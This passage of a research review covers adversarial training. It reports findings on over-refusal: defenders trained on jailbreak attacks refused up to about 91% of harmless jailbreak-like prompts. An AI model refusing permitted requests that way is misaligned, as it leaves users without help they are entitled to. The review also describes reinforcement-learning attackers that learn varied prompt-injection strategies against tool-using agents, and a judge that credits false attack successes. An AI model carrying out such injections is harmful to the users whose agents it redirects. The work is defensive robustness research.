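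The method also has a theoretical guarantee. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium and a plain refusal always earns zero reward, the judge will rate the defender's answer to every prompt as safe. The trained models clearly hadn't reached that point.

### Repetitive attacks in prompt-injection training

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while doing a task. The defender is an agent that can use tools and has to ignore the hidden instruction while still using the rest of the material. Refusing everything would stop the attack but leave the user's task unfinished.

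*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the attacker with more successes doesn't always supply better training data. Against the Qwen3-4B model, an attacker called PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of training tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while another, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.4% and produced 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to break than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

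He and colleagues suspected that PISmith was applying the same few strategies to more tasks. Both attackers already had some incentive to vary their wording, but an attack can use new words and still exploit the same weakness. PIPETTE therefore rewards new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the program breaks these descriptions down into a dictionary of common strategies. A second language model then rates how fully the dictionary explains a new attack. The attacker receives a coverage reward of

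$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success} \times (1 - E)$$

where success is 1 or 0 and $E$ is the rating, scaled from 0 to 1. If two attacks both succeed but have ratings of 0.9 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.8. Failed attacks get nothing, so the attacker can't earn this reward by writing nonsense. The program updates the dictionary regularly so that a strategy stops being new once the attacker has used it.

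This reward changes what the attacker writes next, but the training set still includes every successful attack. The table shows each defender's worst result against three kinds of attack that weren't used in training, two of which search for weaknesses over about 250 attempts per task. Imitation here means training the defender to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection.

| Defender and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
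|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks gave the most robust defender every time. PISmith did worse than RL-Hammer in three of the four rows, but the evidence against it is limited because each figure comes from only 40 test tasks. The gap was eight tasks in the first of those rows and one or two in the others. The training sets also differed in size and sampling, and nobody has checked the strategy ratings against human judgement, so PIPETTE's gain may not come entirely from variety.

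Training agents to resist attacks often made them worse at ordinary tasks. Without any attack, the original Llama agent completed 40.2% of its tasks. After imitation training, this fell to 15.5% when the training attacks came from RL-Hammer, 16.5% when they came from PISmith and 29.9% when they came from PIPETTE. The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it gives feedback on individual words instead of a single score for the whole task. With both additions, the agent completed 41.2%. On a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, the full method cut the success rate of the strongest search attack from 92.5% to 10%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point.

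Variety in the defender's answers may matter too. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a defender on harmful answers it gave when sampled repeatedly. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time before training, 36% after training on independently sampled answers, and 24% after training on answers from a method designed to find varied failures. Another sampling method did worse than independent sampling, at 41%.

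### When the judge is wrong

Chengming Liu and colleagues studied false successes in a system that trains an attacker against a bank's AI safeguards. The attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals, a judge scores them, and the program removes invalid results and near-duplicates before training the attacker on the rest. The system doesn't train the defender, but one trained on the selected attacks would inherit the same errors.

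A single error can change the whole batch, because the program scores each attack relative to the others with the same goal:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attack's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 12 attacks in a group fail and deserve a reward of 0.1. If the judge scores them correctly, the program discards the group because equal rewards give the attacker nothing to learn from. If the judge wrongly gives one attack 0.9, that attack gets an advantage of about 2.3 and the others get about −0.2. The program then keeps the group and trains the attacker to repeat the false success.

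False successes arose in two ways. Some attacks were supposed to hide a particular piece of personal data from a detector but didn't include it, so the detector correctly found nothing. In other cases, the judge counted an attack as successful because the answer contained bad behaviour, even though that behaviour was unrelated to the attack's goal.

For the second problem, one researcher reviewed 274 successes that Opus 4.8 had credited but whose explanations looked doubtful, and found that all of them were false. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81%. Since the researchers picked out suspicious cases, these numbers don't show how often Opus makes such mistakes. Jev also may not be a better judge overall. In a broader comparison, it recognised only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had credited, and that comparison had no human labels to show how many of the disagreements were Jev's mistakes.

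A judge trained to agree with the existing judge can copy the existing judge's errors. Laya's agreement with Opus rose from 53% to 92% after training on Opus's labels, but nobody tested Laya on the 274 false successes.

Missing data was easier to detect. On 800 attacks written by the attacker, Jev wrongly accepted 2.5% of those that lacked the required data and wrongly rejected 3% of those that contained it. A method that read the text from an image wrongly accepted 5% and wrongly rejected 19%, so it would have discarded many valid attacks.

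The system already gives no credit when required data is missing, and it excludes attacks when the target or judge fails to return a usable result. Its more specific judges also check whether the answer achieved the intended goal. Chengming Liu and colleagues tested the alternative judges only on recorded attacks, so it is unknown whether they would improve training.

A false success likely makes the defender refuse unnecessarily. If the judge labels a harmless answer as harmful, a system like Active Attacks would add the prompt to its pool and train the defender to refuse it.

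### The hardest prompts against a random half

Gupta and colleagues kept the attack pool fixed and changed only which prompts the defender trained on. They scored each prompt by the share of the 64 answers to it that at least two of three judges called harmful. They dropped prompts that never succeeded, because the defender could learn nothing from them, and prompts that always succeeded, because there was no safe answer to learn from. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B.

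One version of each defender trained on the hardest half of its pool and another on a random half. Each prompt had the same safe answer in both versions. In a second pair of experiments, Gupta and colleagues alternated the attacks with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The table shows how often WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded and how often the defenders refused its harmless, jailbreak-like prompts.

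| Training prompts | 8B: attacks that worked | 8B: harmless prompts refused | 3B: attacks that worked | 3B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |

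Training on attacks alone made both defenders refuse most of these harmless prompts, and selection made little difference. With harmless prompts added to the training data, choosing the hardest attacks lowered the attack success rate by about three points but raised unnecessary refusals by 14 to 19 points. The defender may have become more willing to refuse rather than better at recognising harm. Gupta and colleagues report results from only one random seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

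No published experiment appears to make the same comparison with a predictive critic, training a language model on attacks chosen from a fixed pool either by the critic or at random. Gupta and colleagues' score comes from answers the defender gave, so a critic trained to predict it would at best reproduce their ranking with less computation. To produce a better defender than training on the hardest half did, a critic would probably have to predict something other than the failure rate, such as how much the defender would learn from each prompt.

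## How does the design of the critic affect robustness?

A critic can identify damaging attacks only if its predictions are accurate for the actions those attacks cause. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots whose sensor readings are under attack. The critic doesn't select attacks in these experiments, but the results are relevant to selection because a critic that can't distinguish harmful perturbations from harmless ones would also rank a pool of perturbations badly.

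### Following an ordinary critic

The standard critic attack applies projected gradient descent to the defender's sensor reading:

$$\hat s_{k+1} = \text{proj}\left[\hat s_k - \eta\,\nabla_{\hat s_k}\, Q\bigl(s, \pi(\hat s_k)\bigr)\right]$$

The true state is $s$, the altered reading after $k$ steps is $\hat s_k$, and $\pi(\hat s_k)$ is the defender's action given that reading. The step size is $\eta$, and "proj" is the projection. The attack searches for a reading that makes the defender choose the action the critic rates worst.

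The first input to $Q$ stays at the true state because the attack changes only what the defender observes. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) corrected an earlier version of the attack that used the altered observation as this input, and found that the corrected attack worked better. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same form with two kinds of critic, one for rewards and one for safety costs. It keeps the true state because a critic may be unreliable on states it was not trained on.

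The same group later compared the critic attack with random noise and with stronger attacks in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They tested one defender trained with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and another with SA-PPO, which adds a penalty if a permitted change in the reading changes the action much. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A lower return means a stronger attack.

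| Attack on Hopper | PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 3,705 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 2,710 |
| Defender's own critic | 1,464 | 3,789 |
| Largest change in action | 1,410 | 2,652 |
| Robust Sarsa critic | 794 | 1,130 |
| Learned attacker | 636 | 1,076 |

The critic attack lowered the PPO defender's score more than random noise did. The SA-PPO defender scored slightly higher under the critic attack than with no attack, but random noise lowered its score by about 1,000 points. Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on defenders that were already trained, so the table compares attacks at test time, not training methods.

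Their full results cover seven kinds of defender on four robots, and the critic attack did less damage than noise in 14 of the 28 cases. However, the large gap for SA-PPO on Hopper may be unusual. In the 2020 tests, with the same perturbation limit, an SA-PPO defender scored 3,698 under the critic attack and 3,709 under noise.

Part of the problem is that PPO's critic learns $V$, the value of a state, and not $Q$, the value of taking an action in a state. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the attack look for the observation with the lowest $V$. That observation describes a state that would be bad to be in, but showing it to the agent may not lead to a bad action.

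Suppose the robot is upright and the attack can make it appear to lean slightly, with $V = 2$, or to be in mid-stride, with $V = 9$. The attack picks the lean because its $V$ is lower, and the robot responds with a gentle correction that does little harm. The mid-stride reading would have triggered a hard push and toppled the robot. An accurate $Q$ for the true state would have been lower for the push than for the gentle correction.

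### Which policy the critic evaluates

Even when a defender comes with a $Q$, that $Q$ may not be good enough to attack with. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack fails if the critic is poorly trained or its gradient is misleading. The critic is also a by-product of training that the finished defender doesn't use, so a weak critic can make a fragile defender look robust. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted a test that didn't depend on the critic.

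Their answer was Robust Sarsa, which trains a new critic for the finished defender. The program runs the defender, records each action $a$ and the next action $a'$, and minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\bigr]^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \bigl[Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\bigr]^2$$

The first sum is the squared TD error. Because $a'$ is the action the defender actually takes next, the critic learns the value of the defender's policy. The second sum penalises the critic if its prediction changes sharply for a nearby action, where $B(a_i)$ is a small range around the recorded action. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the advantage estimate.

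The recorded data contains only actions that the defender took, so the critic's predictions for other actions are partly guesses. If an action of 0.50 is worth 10 and the critic wrongly gives 0.51 a value of 2, the attack will push the defender towards 0.51 and achieve almost nothing. The penalty removes these false dips in value. The program gradually widens the range $B$ during training. It uses an upper bound on the penalty because the exact maximum is too hard to find for a neural network.

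Zhang and colleagues also trained the new critic without the penalty. The table shows the same defenders' return under attacks from both versions. DDPG is another actor-critic algorithm.

| Robot and defender | Attack from critic without penalty | Attack from critic with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 716 | 1,036 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 1,000 | 92 |
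| Ant, DDPG | 700 | 336 |

On the inverted pendulum, the first critic's attack had no effect, while the second's removed almost all of the return. The penalty made the attack stronger in 19 of the paper's 25 pairs, weaker in five, and no different in one. Some of the differences are tiny, and on the Humanoid robot the penalty weakened the attack on the PPO defender.

This is one of the few comparisons that change only the critic and keep the defender and attack procedure the same. It measures attack strength, not the robustness a defender would gain from training on the attacks. The version with the penalty also had more chances to produce a strong attack, because Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the most damaging. They also give two different perturbation limits, 0.05 and 0.075, for the same Robust Sarsa scores on Hopper, so the Hopper comparison may not be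 fair.

A critic that evaluates one fixed policy is practical after training but awkward during training, because it goes out of date as the defender changes. To deal with this, AlignADV adds the critics of expert drivers to the defender's own, and Schott and colleagues keep updating a separate critic that takes the attack's strength as an input.

### Clean or attacked experience

A critic trained only on normal episodes has to extrapolate to what happens after an attack. If the defender trains under critic attacks, its own critic can learn from attacked episodes too, but the results depended heavily on how this was done. When Zhang and colleagues used critic attacks on half of a PPO defender's training steps, its return on Hopper without any attack was 174, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. When they attacked every step, the return was 6, and in both cases the defender had hardly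 learned to move.

In the 2021 experiments, defenders trained on critic attacks did learn to run, but their robustness was still poor, as the next table shows. Each figure is a defender's lowest average return under any of six kinds of attack. The defender is the one with median robustness out of 21 training runs.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no attacks | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
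| PPO, critic attacks | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| PPO, learned attacker | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| SA-PPO, no attacks | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Compared with training without attacks, training on critic attacks made the defender less robust on two robots and more robust on the other two. On all four robots, random noise did more damage to these defenders than the critic attack did, so they may have learned to resist little beyond the critic attack's particular errors. These results need some caution because, on two of the robots, the scores under the critic attack and with no attack have the same mean and standard deviation, which could be a copying mistake.

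The learned attacker is a second actor-critic agent that alters the defender's readings. Its reward at each step is the negative of the defender's, so its critic learns from attacked episodes and predicts how much reward the defender will lose to the attacks over the rest of the episode. The program trains the attacker for a while with the defender fixed, then trains the defender with the attacker fixed, and repeats. This attacker can settle for causing the defender a small loss now if that leads to a much larger one later. Against the PPO defenders on Ant and HalfCheetah, it made the robot move backwards, whereas Robust Sarsa mostly just stopped the robot from moving.

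Training with this attacker gave better worst-case returns than training on critic attacks for every robot. This supports the use of attacked experience only indirectly, because the learned attacker replaces the whole attack procedure, not just the critic's training data. In Zhang and colleagues' table, SA-PPO, which trains without attacks, did better than training with the learned attacker on all four robots, although they write that the learned attacker did better on Hopper and Walker2d. The most robust defenders combined the learned attacker with the SA-PPO penalty and a recurrent network, which lets the defender use its past readings.

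A more direct finding concerns the defender's critic, which can receive either the true state or the altered reading during an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that the defender did worse when they trained both its policy and its advantage estimates on the true state. The defender can act only on the altered reading, and different true states may produce the same reading. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and it does not isolate the critic's effect because it also changes the policy's input.

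Collecting experience under attack also takes extra simulator time, and that experience soon becomes outdated. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) explains that a learned attacker needs episodes from the current defender. This makes it a poor fit for algorithms that constantly update the defender from stored steps.

### Ordinary or worst-case return

An ordinary critic can rank one policy above another that does better under attack. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states and two actions, in which the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no attacker, the best policy has a value of 100 and a random policy has 50. An attacker who can swap the defender's observations makes the first policy choose wrongly every time, and its value falls to 0. The random policy ignores its observations, so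 its value stays at 50.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train a second critic to estimate the return under the worst permitted attack. Their method, WocaR, does this without an attacker and learns from the defender's normal episodes. An ordinary critic moves its prediction for a step towards $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$, where $\pi(s')$ is the action the defender would take next. The worst-case critic moves towards

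$$r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A(s')} Q_{\text{worst}}(s', a')$$

$A(s')$ is the set of actions that the defender would choose for at least one permitted perturbation of $s'$. The update assumes that the attacker will trick the defender into the worst of these actions, and will do so again at every later step.

Suppose a simulated car can turn onto a narrow bridge or a wide road. On either one, it then goes straight or swerves, and the episode ends. The defender normally goes straight, but a permitted attack can make it swerve.

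| Next state | Return if it goes straight | Return if it swerves | Ordinary value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Road | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

With no reward for the turn itself and $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary targets are 9 for the bridge and 6.3 for the road. The worst-case targets are 0 and 5.4. The ordinary critic therefore rates the bridge higher, while the worst-case critic rates the road higher.

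The ranking depends on both the place and the defender. If the defender learned to go straight on the bridge under every permitted reading, $A$ would contain only that action and the bridge's worst-case value would rise to 10. A defender can improve its worst-case value by avoiding the bridge or by becoming harder to fool there.

Liang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the true worst-case values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ an error of 10 falls to about 3.5 or less after ten rounds. The classical robust value iteration algorithm, which Schott and colleagues extend, converges for the same reason, but it takes the minimum over the ways the environment might respond. The proofs don't cover neural networks, which make only approximate updates.

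The set $A$ is also hard to calculate exactly. The program computes upper and lower bounds on the policy network's output over all permitted readings and treats every action within those bounds as possible, which may include actions that no attack could cause. The critic's target value is then no higher than the true worst case, and loose bounds would make safe states look dangerous.

WocaR uses the worst-case critic to train the defender to prefer actions with a high return both normally and under attack. It also adds a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's, with a larger weight in states where the choice of action matters more. For defenders that learn $Q$, that weight is

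$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the example, the bridge gets a weight of 10 and the road a weight of 1. This weighting is the closest WocaR comes to guided selection, since a critic's output determines where the program concentrates its robustness training.

On the Atari game BankHeist, the WocaR defender scored 754 under the strongest attack tested, while two earlier methods that smooth the network scored 508 and 489. Without attacks, it scored 1,220, which was between their scores. Liang and colleagues also tested WocaR on simulated robots. It needed half as many training steps as the learned-attacker methods on three robots and three quarters as many on Ant. On Walker2d, its worst-case reward was 20% higher than that of the best learned-attacker method. The WocaR defender kept its body low, while one defender trained against a learned attacker hopped on one leg. The hopping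 may show that this defender had adapted to a single attacker.

These results don't isolate the critic's effect, because WocaR also changes the defender's objective and the smoothness penalty. Liang and colleagues also found that removing the weights $w(s)$ made the defender less robust on HalfCheetah, and that adding them to SA-PPO made its defender more robust. This is fairly direct evidence that a critic can identify the states where robustness matters, although a comparison with randomly assigned weights would make it stronger. When they removed the whole smoothness penalty on Hopper, WocaR still beat the learned-attacker methods, which suggests that the worst-case critic helps by itself.

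They also compared the critic's estimates with the returns under the strongest attack during training. The two rose and fell together, but on different scales because the program normalises rewards. The estimates therefore seem to show whether a defender is becoming more robust, but not what return to expect. It is also unclear how widely the method applies. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* notes that WocaR worked with stored experience in games with a few discrete actions, but nobody had shown the same for continuous actions such as joint torques.

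Assuming an attack at every step may be too pessimistic. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) uses TD updates that assume an attack with a set probability. If that probability were 10% in the example, the bridge would be worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$ and the road 6.9, so the bridge would still be better. The road becomes better only when the probability exceeds one third.

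The assumed probability doesn't have to be exact. In tests on two small grid worlds, defenders trained with an assumed probability of 0.1 beat the ordinary methods in most cases, even when the real probability was different. In one of the grid worlds, the ordinary method SARSA did about as well on average but was much less stable. The defenders used the same kind of algorithm as the ordinary methods with a different learning target, so the comparison comes close to changing only the critic. However, these problems are far simpler than controlling a walking robot.

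### One critic or several

A single critic network doesn't show how uncertain its estimates are, but disagreement among several critics that learn the same task from different starting points gives a rough measure. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in a setting where the adversary pushes on a simulated robot's body. The defender and the adversary each have an actor and a group of critics. All the critics in a group learn from the same target, so *UACER* gives them different initial weights and randomly chosen activation functions to keep them from becoming alike.

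The actor learns from a combined estimate:

$$Q_E = \mu + \beta\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the critics' predictions, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls exponentially to nearly 0 during training.

Suppose three critics predict returns of 4, 6 and 8 for one action, and 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 for another. The means are 6 and 7, and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.1. At the start of training, the combined estimates are 8 and 7.1, so the actor favours the first action, about which the critics disagree. By the end, the estimates are close to 6 and 7, so the actor favours the second. Many earlier methods take the lowest prediction instead, which would give 4 and 6.9. This would discourage the defender from trying the uncertain action.

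The adversary follows the same rule with its rewards reversed, so early in training it favours pushes whose effects its critics estimate differently. This resembles choosing attacks by uncertainty, although the adversary's network generates the pushes rather than picking them from a pool.

Wu and colleagues built their method on QARL, an earlier form of adversarial training that uses the standard pair of critics for each player. After training, they fixed each defender and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows the defenders' average returns and the spread over five runs.

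| Task | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Cheetah | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

The gain is large on the first three tasks and within the margin of error on the fourth. QARL's wide spread on the pole task suggests that its defender learned to swing up the pole in some runs and failed in the rest. On all four tasks, UACER's returns also fell less on average between successive tests during training than QARL's did. On Cheetah, however, ordinary training without an adversary was steadier than either method.

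Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to changing only the critics while measuring the robustness of trained defenders, but it changes them for both players. Some of the gain may come from an adversary that learned to push in ways that taught the defender more. Giving extra critics only to the defender would separate the two effects.

Wu and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately, measuring returns when the robot's mass, friction or other properties changed. They report that the larger group of critics and the measures to keep it diverse both helped. Their "no ensemble" version still has two critics, so the comparison doesn't show how a single critic would perform. On Hopper, a falling $\beta$ gave more robust defenders than fixing it at 0, which uses the plain mean, or at 1. An exponential fall did better than a steady one. The disagreement between critics was therefore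 useful early in training but harmful when it kept its full influence to the end.

Their mathematical guarantee is weaker than these experiments. If each critic is right on average, the combined estimate is supposed to approach the true value as training continues. But the proof treats the mean of the critics as exactly equal to the true value, which doesn't follow for a finite number of critics. If five critics had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error of their mean would still have a standard deviation of about 0.9, however small $\beta$ became. Real critics trained on the same data and target also share some of their errors, and neither averaging the critics nor measuring their disagreement can reveal a mistake they all make.

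## When has guided selection failed to beat random selection?

The most direct test would train two defenders on the same store of attacks, one sampling by a critic's score or TD error and the other uniformly. No published experiment appears to do exactly this. AlignADV comes closest, but its program built new attacks on most of the recordings that its predictor chose. The tests on image classifiers and language models used scores from measured results instead of a critic.

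Most of the evidence on critic-based scores therefore comes from environment design, where the candidates are levels and random selection is called domain randomisation. A program would use the same scores to choose which attacks to replay, although the levels aren't deliberate attacks.

### Regret scores against random levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested in four settings whether scores meant to estimate regret choose better levels than chance does. Two settings were versions of JaxNav, one with a single robot and one with four, in which wheeled robots use laser range readings to steer around simulated obstacles to a goal. The others were Minigrid, a maze in which the defender sees only a few squares ahead, and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with three million combinations of rules and goals.

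They compared domain randomisation with Prioritized Level Replay, using both positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo as scores, and with ACCEL, which also makes random edits to high-scoring levels. They tuned the learning algorithm for domain randomisation and kept those settings for every method, which may have helped the random baseline slightly. They then tuned the selection methods separately, using 90 training runs for Prioritized Level Replay and 270 for ACCEL in JaxNav, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain weak results.

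Defenders in this field are usually tested on a handful of hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues added a test of the worst cases. They drew 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, ran each defender ten times on every level, and picked the $\alpha$% of levels on which it did worst. They then ran the defender again on those levels and reported its average success, known as the conditional value at risk.

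The second run is necessary because some levels look hard only because the defender was unlucky. Suppose a defender solves every level 80% of the time. In ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, it would fail five or more times on about 330 of them. If the experimenters reported only the first run, the defender would seem to have hundreds of weaknesses. In the second run, its success on those levels would return to about 80%.

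With four robots, none of the established regret-based methods beat domain randomisation. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates across all levels. Most methods also did about equally well on the hand-designed Minigrid mazes. When Rutherford and colleagues tested the Minigrid defenders on mazes with at most half the usual number of walls, the differences between methods nearly disappeared. Selection adds little when training on ordinary random levels is already enough to do well on the test.

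### What the scores selected

To find out why the scores did so poorly, Rutherford and colleagues compared them with a simple measure of learnability:

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the defender's success rate on the level, which is the chance that an attempt gives it a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is its room for improvement. The product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p = 0.05$, so a level the defender solves half the time scores about five times as high as one it solves once in 20 attempts. The score is zero at $p = 0$, where the defender never succeeds, and at $p = 1$, where it has nothing left to learn. The program calculates the score from recorded successes and failures, without a critic.

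They collected 2,500 levels for one robot, spread evenly from those the defender always failed to those it always solved, and calculated all the scores. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with success rate, whereas true regret on solvable levels should fall as the defender succeeds more often. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the defender had already mastered scored as high as the useful ones.

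The contents of the replay buffers show the consequences. The table gives averages over training and across three runs. The last two rows come from Sampling for Learnability, the method Rutherford and colleagues built on their new score.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized Level Replay, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Prioritized Level Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
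| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the levels selected using the critic's scores were hardly more useful than random ones, though the comparison is approximate because each method trained its own defender. Random levels had a median success rate of 99% but a mean of 69%, which suggests that most were easy and many of the others were impossible or nearly so. The regret scores seem to have removed many of the impossible levels and kept the easy ones.

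### Selecting by measured success

In JaxNav, Sampling for Learnability draws 5,000 random levels every 50 training updates, runs the defender on all of them, and keeps the 100 with the highest $p(1-p)$. The defender trains on levels drawn uniformly from those 100 until the next selection. In Minigrid, half of each training batch still consists of new random levels.

This method had the best worst-case results in all four settings. It also selects from random levels, so the pool contained better training levels than domain randomisation was using, and selecting by regret score had missed them. Two further experiments support this explanation. Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with learnability as the score improved the results of Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, and replacing learnability with positive value loss made the new method's results worse.

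An idealised version of regret also worked. Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by $1-p$ after removing all unsolvable levels, which requires information a training program doesn't normally have. With one robot, this method performed as well as the new one. It performed poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because they have $p = 0$ and therefore get the highest score.

Leaving out levels that the defender always or never solved explains only part of the gain, and the ranking of the remaining levels also matters. A version that gave every remaining level the same score beat all the established regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than $p(1-p)$ did. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 60% did best of all, and one that peaked at 99% did badly, although both gave zero to the levels that the defender always or never solved.

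The main drawback is that measuring $p$ requires simulation. Rutherford and colleagues could run up to 25,000 levels in parallel on a graphics processor, so scoring took little time. In two settings, they shortened the new method's training to keep the total time comparable. They didn't do this with four robots, where a run took 25.2 hours compared with 18.3 for ACCEL, so the new method used 38% more compute in that comparison. Measuring $p$ would take much longer with a slow simulator or a language model.

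A measured success rate is also unreliable for the hardest useful levels. If the defender solves a level 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and the level then scores zero. A critic could in principle estimate $p$ without any attempts. Rutherford and colleagues mention ProCuRL, an earlier method for a fixed pool of tasks, which estimates $p$ with the defender's value function. The accuracy of the score would then depend on the critic.

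The method also applies only where outcomes are deterministic and each attempt either succeeds or fails. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns on a level, but they didn't test this.

### A regret score that counts setbacks

Later researchers tried to repair the regret scores. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that a hard level should often go worse than the critic expects, whereas positive value loss counts only the steps that go better. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures how far the defender's prospects fall below their highest point. Let

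$$R_t^{(m)} = \sum_{k=t}^{t+m-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m})$$

be the return estimated from step $t$ after watching the next $m$ steps. It adds the rewards the defender received in those steps to the critic's prediction for the state it reached. The estimate of regret over $n$ steps is

$$G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le m \le n} R_t^{(m)} - R_t^{(n)}$$

The maximum serves as an estimate of the best achievable return. If the critic were exact and the environment deterministic, the defender could achieve that return by repeating its first $m$ actions and then following its policy, so the maximum could never exceed the true best return. With a learned critic, it can. The program averages $G$ over different values of $n$ and over the steps of the episode, and sets the score to zero if the defender has never solved the level.

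The driving levels used earlier to compare the regret scores show the difference. On the merge, the critic predicted a return of 8, but the car crashed and earned 0. Positive value loss scored this level zero, but the new estimate, taken to the end of the episode, is $8 - 0 = 8$. On the bend, the critic predicted 4 and the car earned 10, so the highest estimate is also the final one and the score is zero. The new score therefore ranks the merge first, whereas positive value loss ranked the bend first.

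Mead and colleagues tested it in Minigrid mazes with a key and a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to storage squares. The table shows how many hand-designed test levels the defenders solved, averaged over eight training runs.

| Selection method | Score | Standard mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Prioritized Level Replay | Positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
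| Prioritized Level Replay | Maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Prioritized Level Replay | Maximised Negative Advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | Maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | Maximised Negative Advantage | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Sampling for Learnability | $p(1-p)$ | 88% | 68% | 2% |

The clearest failure of guided selection in this literature occurred in the key mazes. A defender trained on random levels solved 52% of the test mazes, while one trained with replay prioritised by positive value loss solved 3%. The defender can reach the goal without the key in most random mazes, but needs it in every test maze. A score that steers training away from the few mazes where the key matters can therefore greatly reduce test performance. Changing only the score's formula, with the same kind of critic and the same replay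 rule, raised the result from 3% to 84%.

Maximised Negative Advantage beat domain randomisation in all three settings. In the key mazes, a replay run took 6.9 hours and a random run took 12, so extra computing time doesn't explain this. But in Sokoban, the new score only equalled another score, maximum Monte Carlo, when used for replay, and did much worse with ACCEL.

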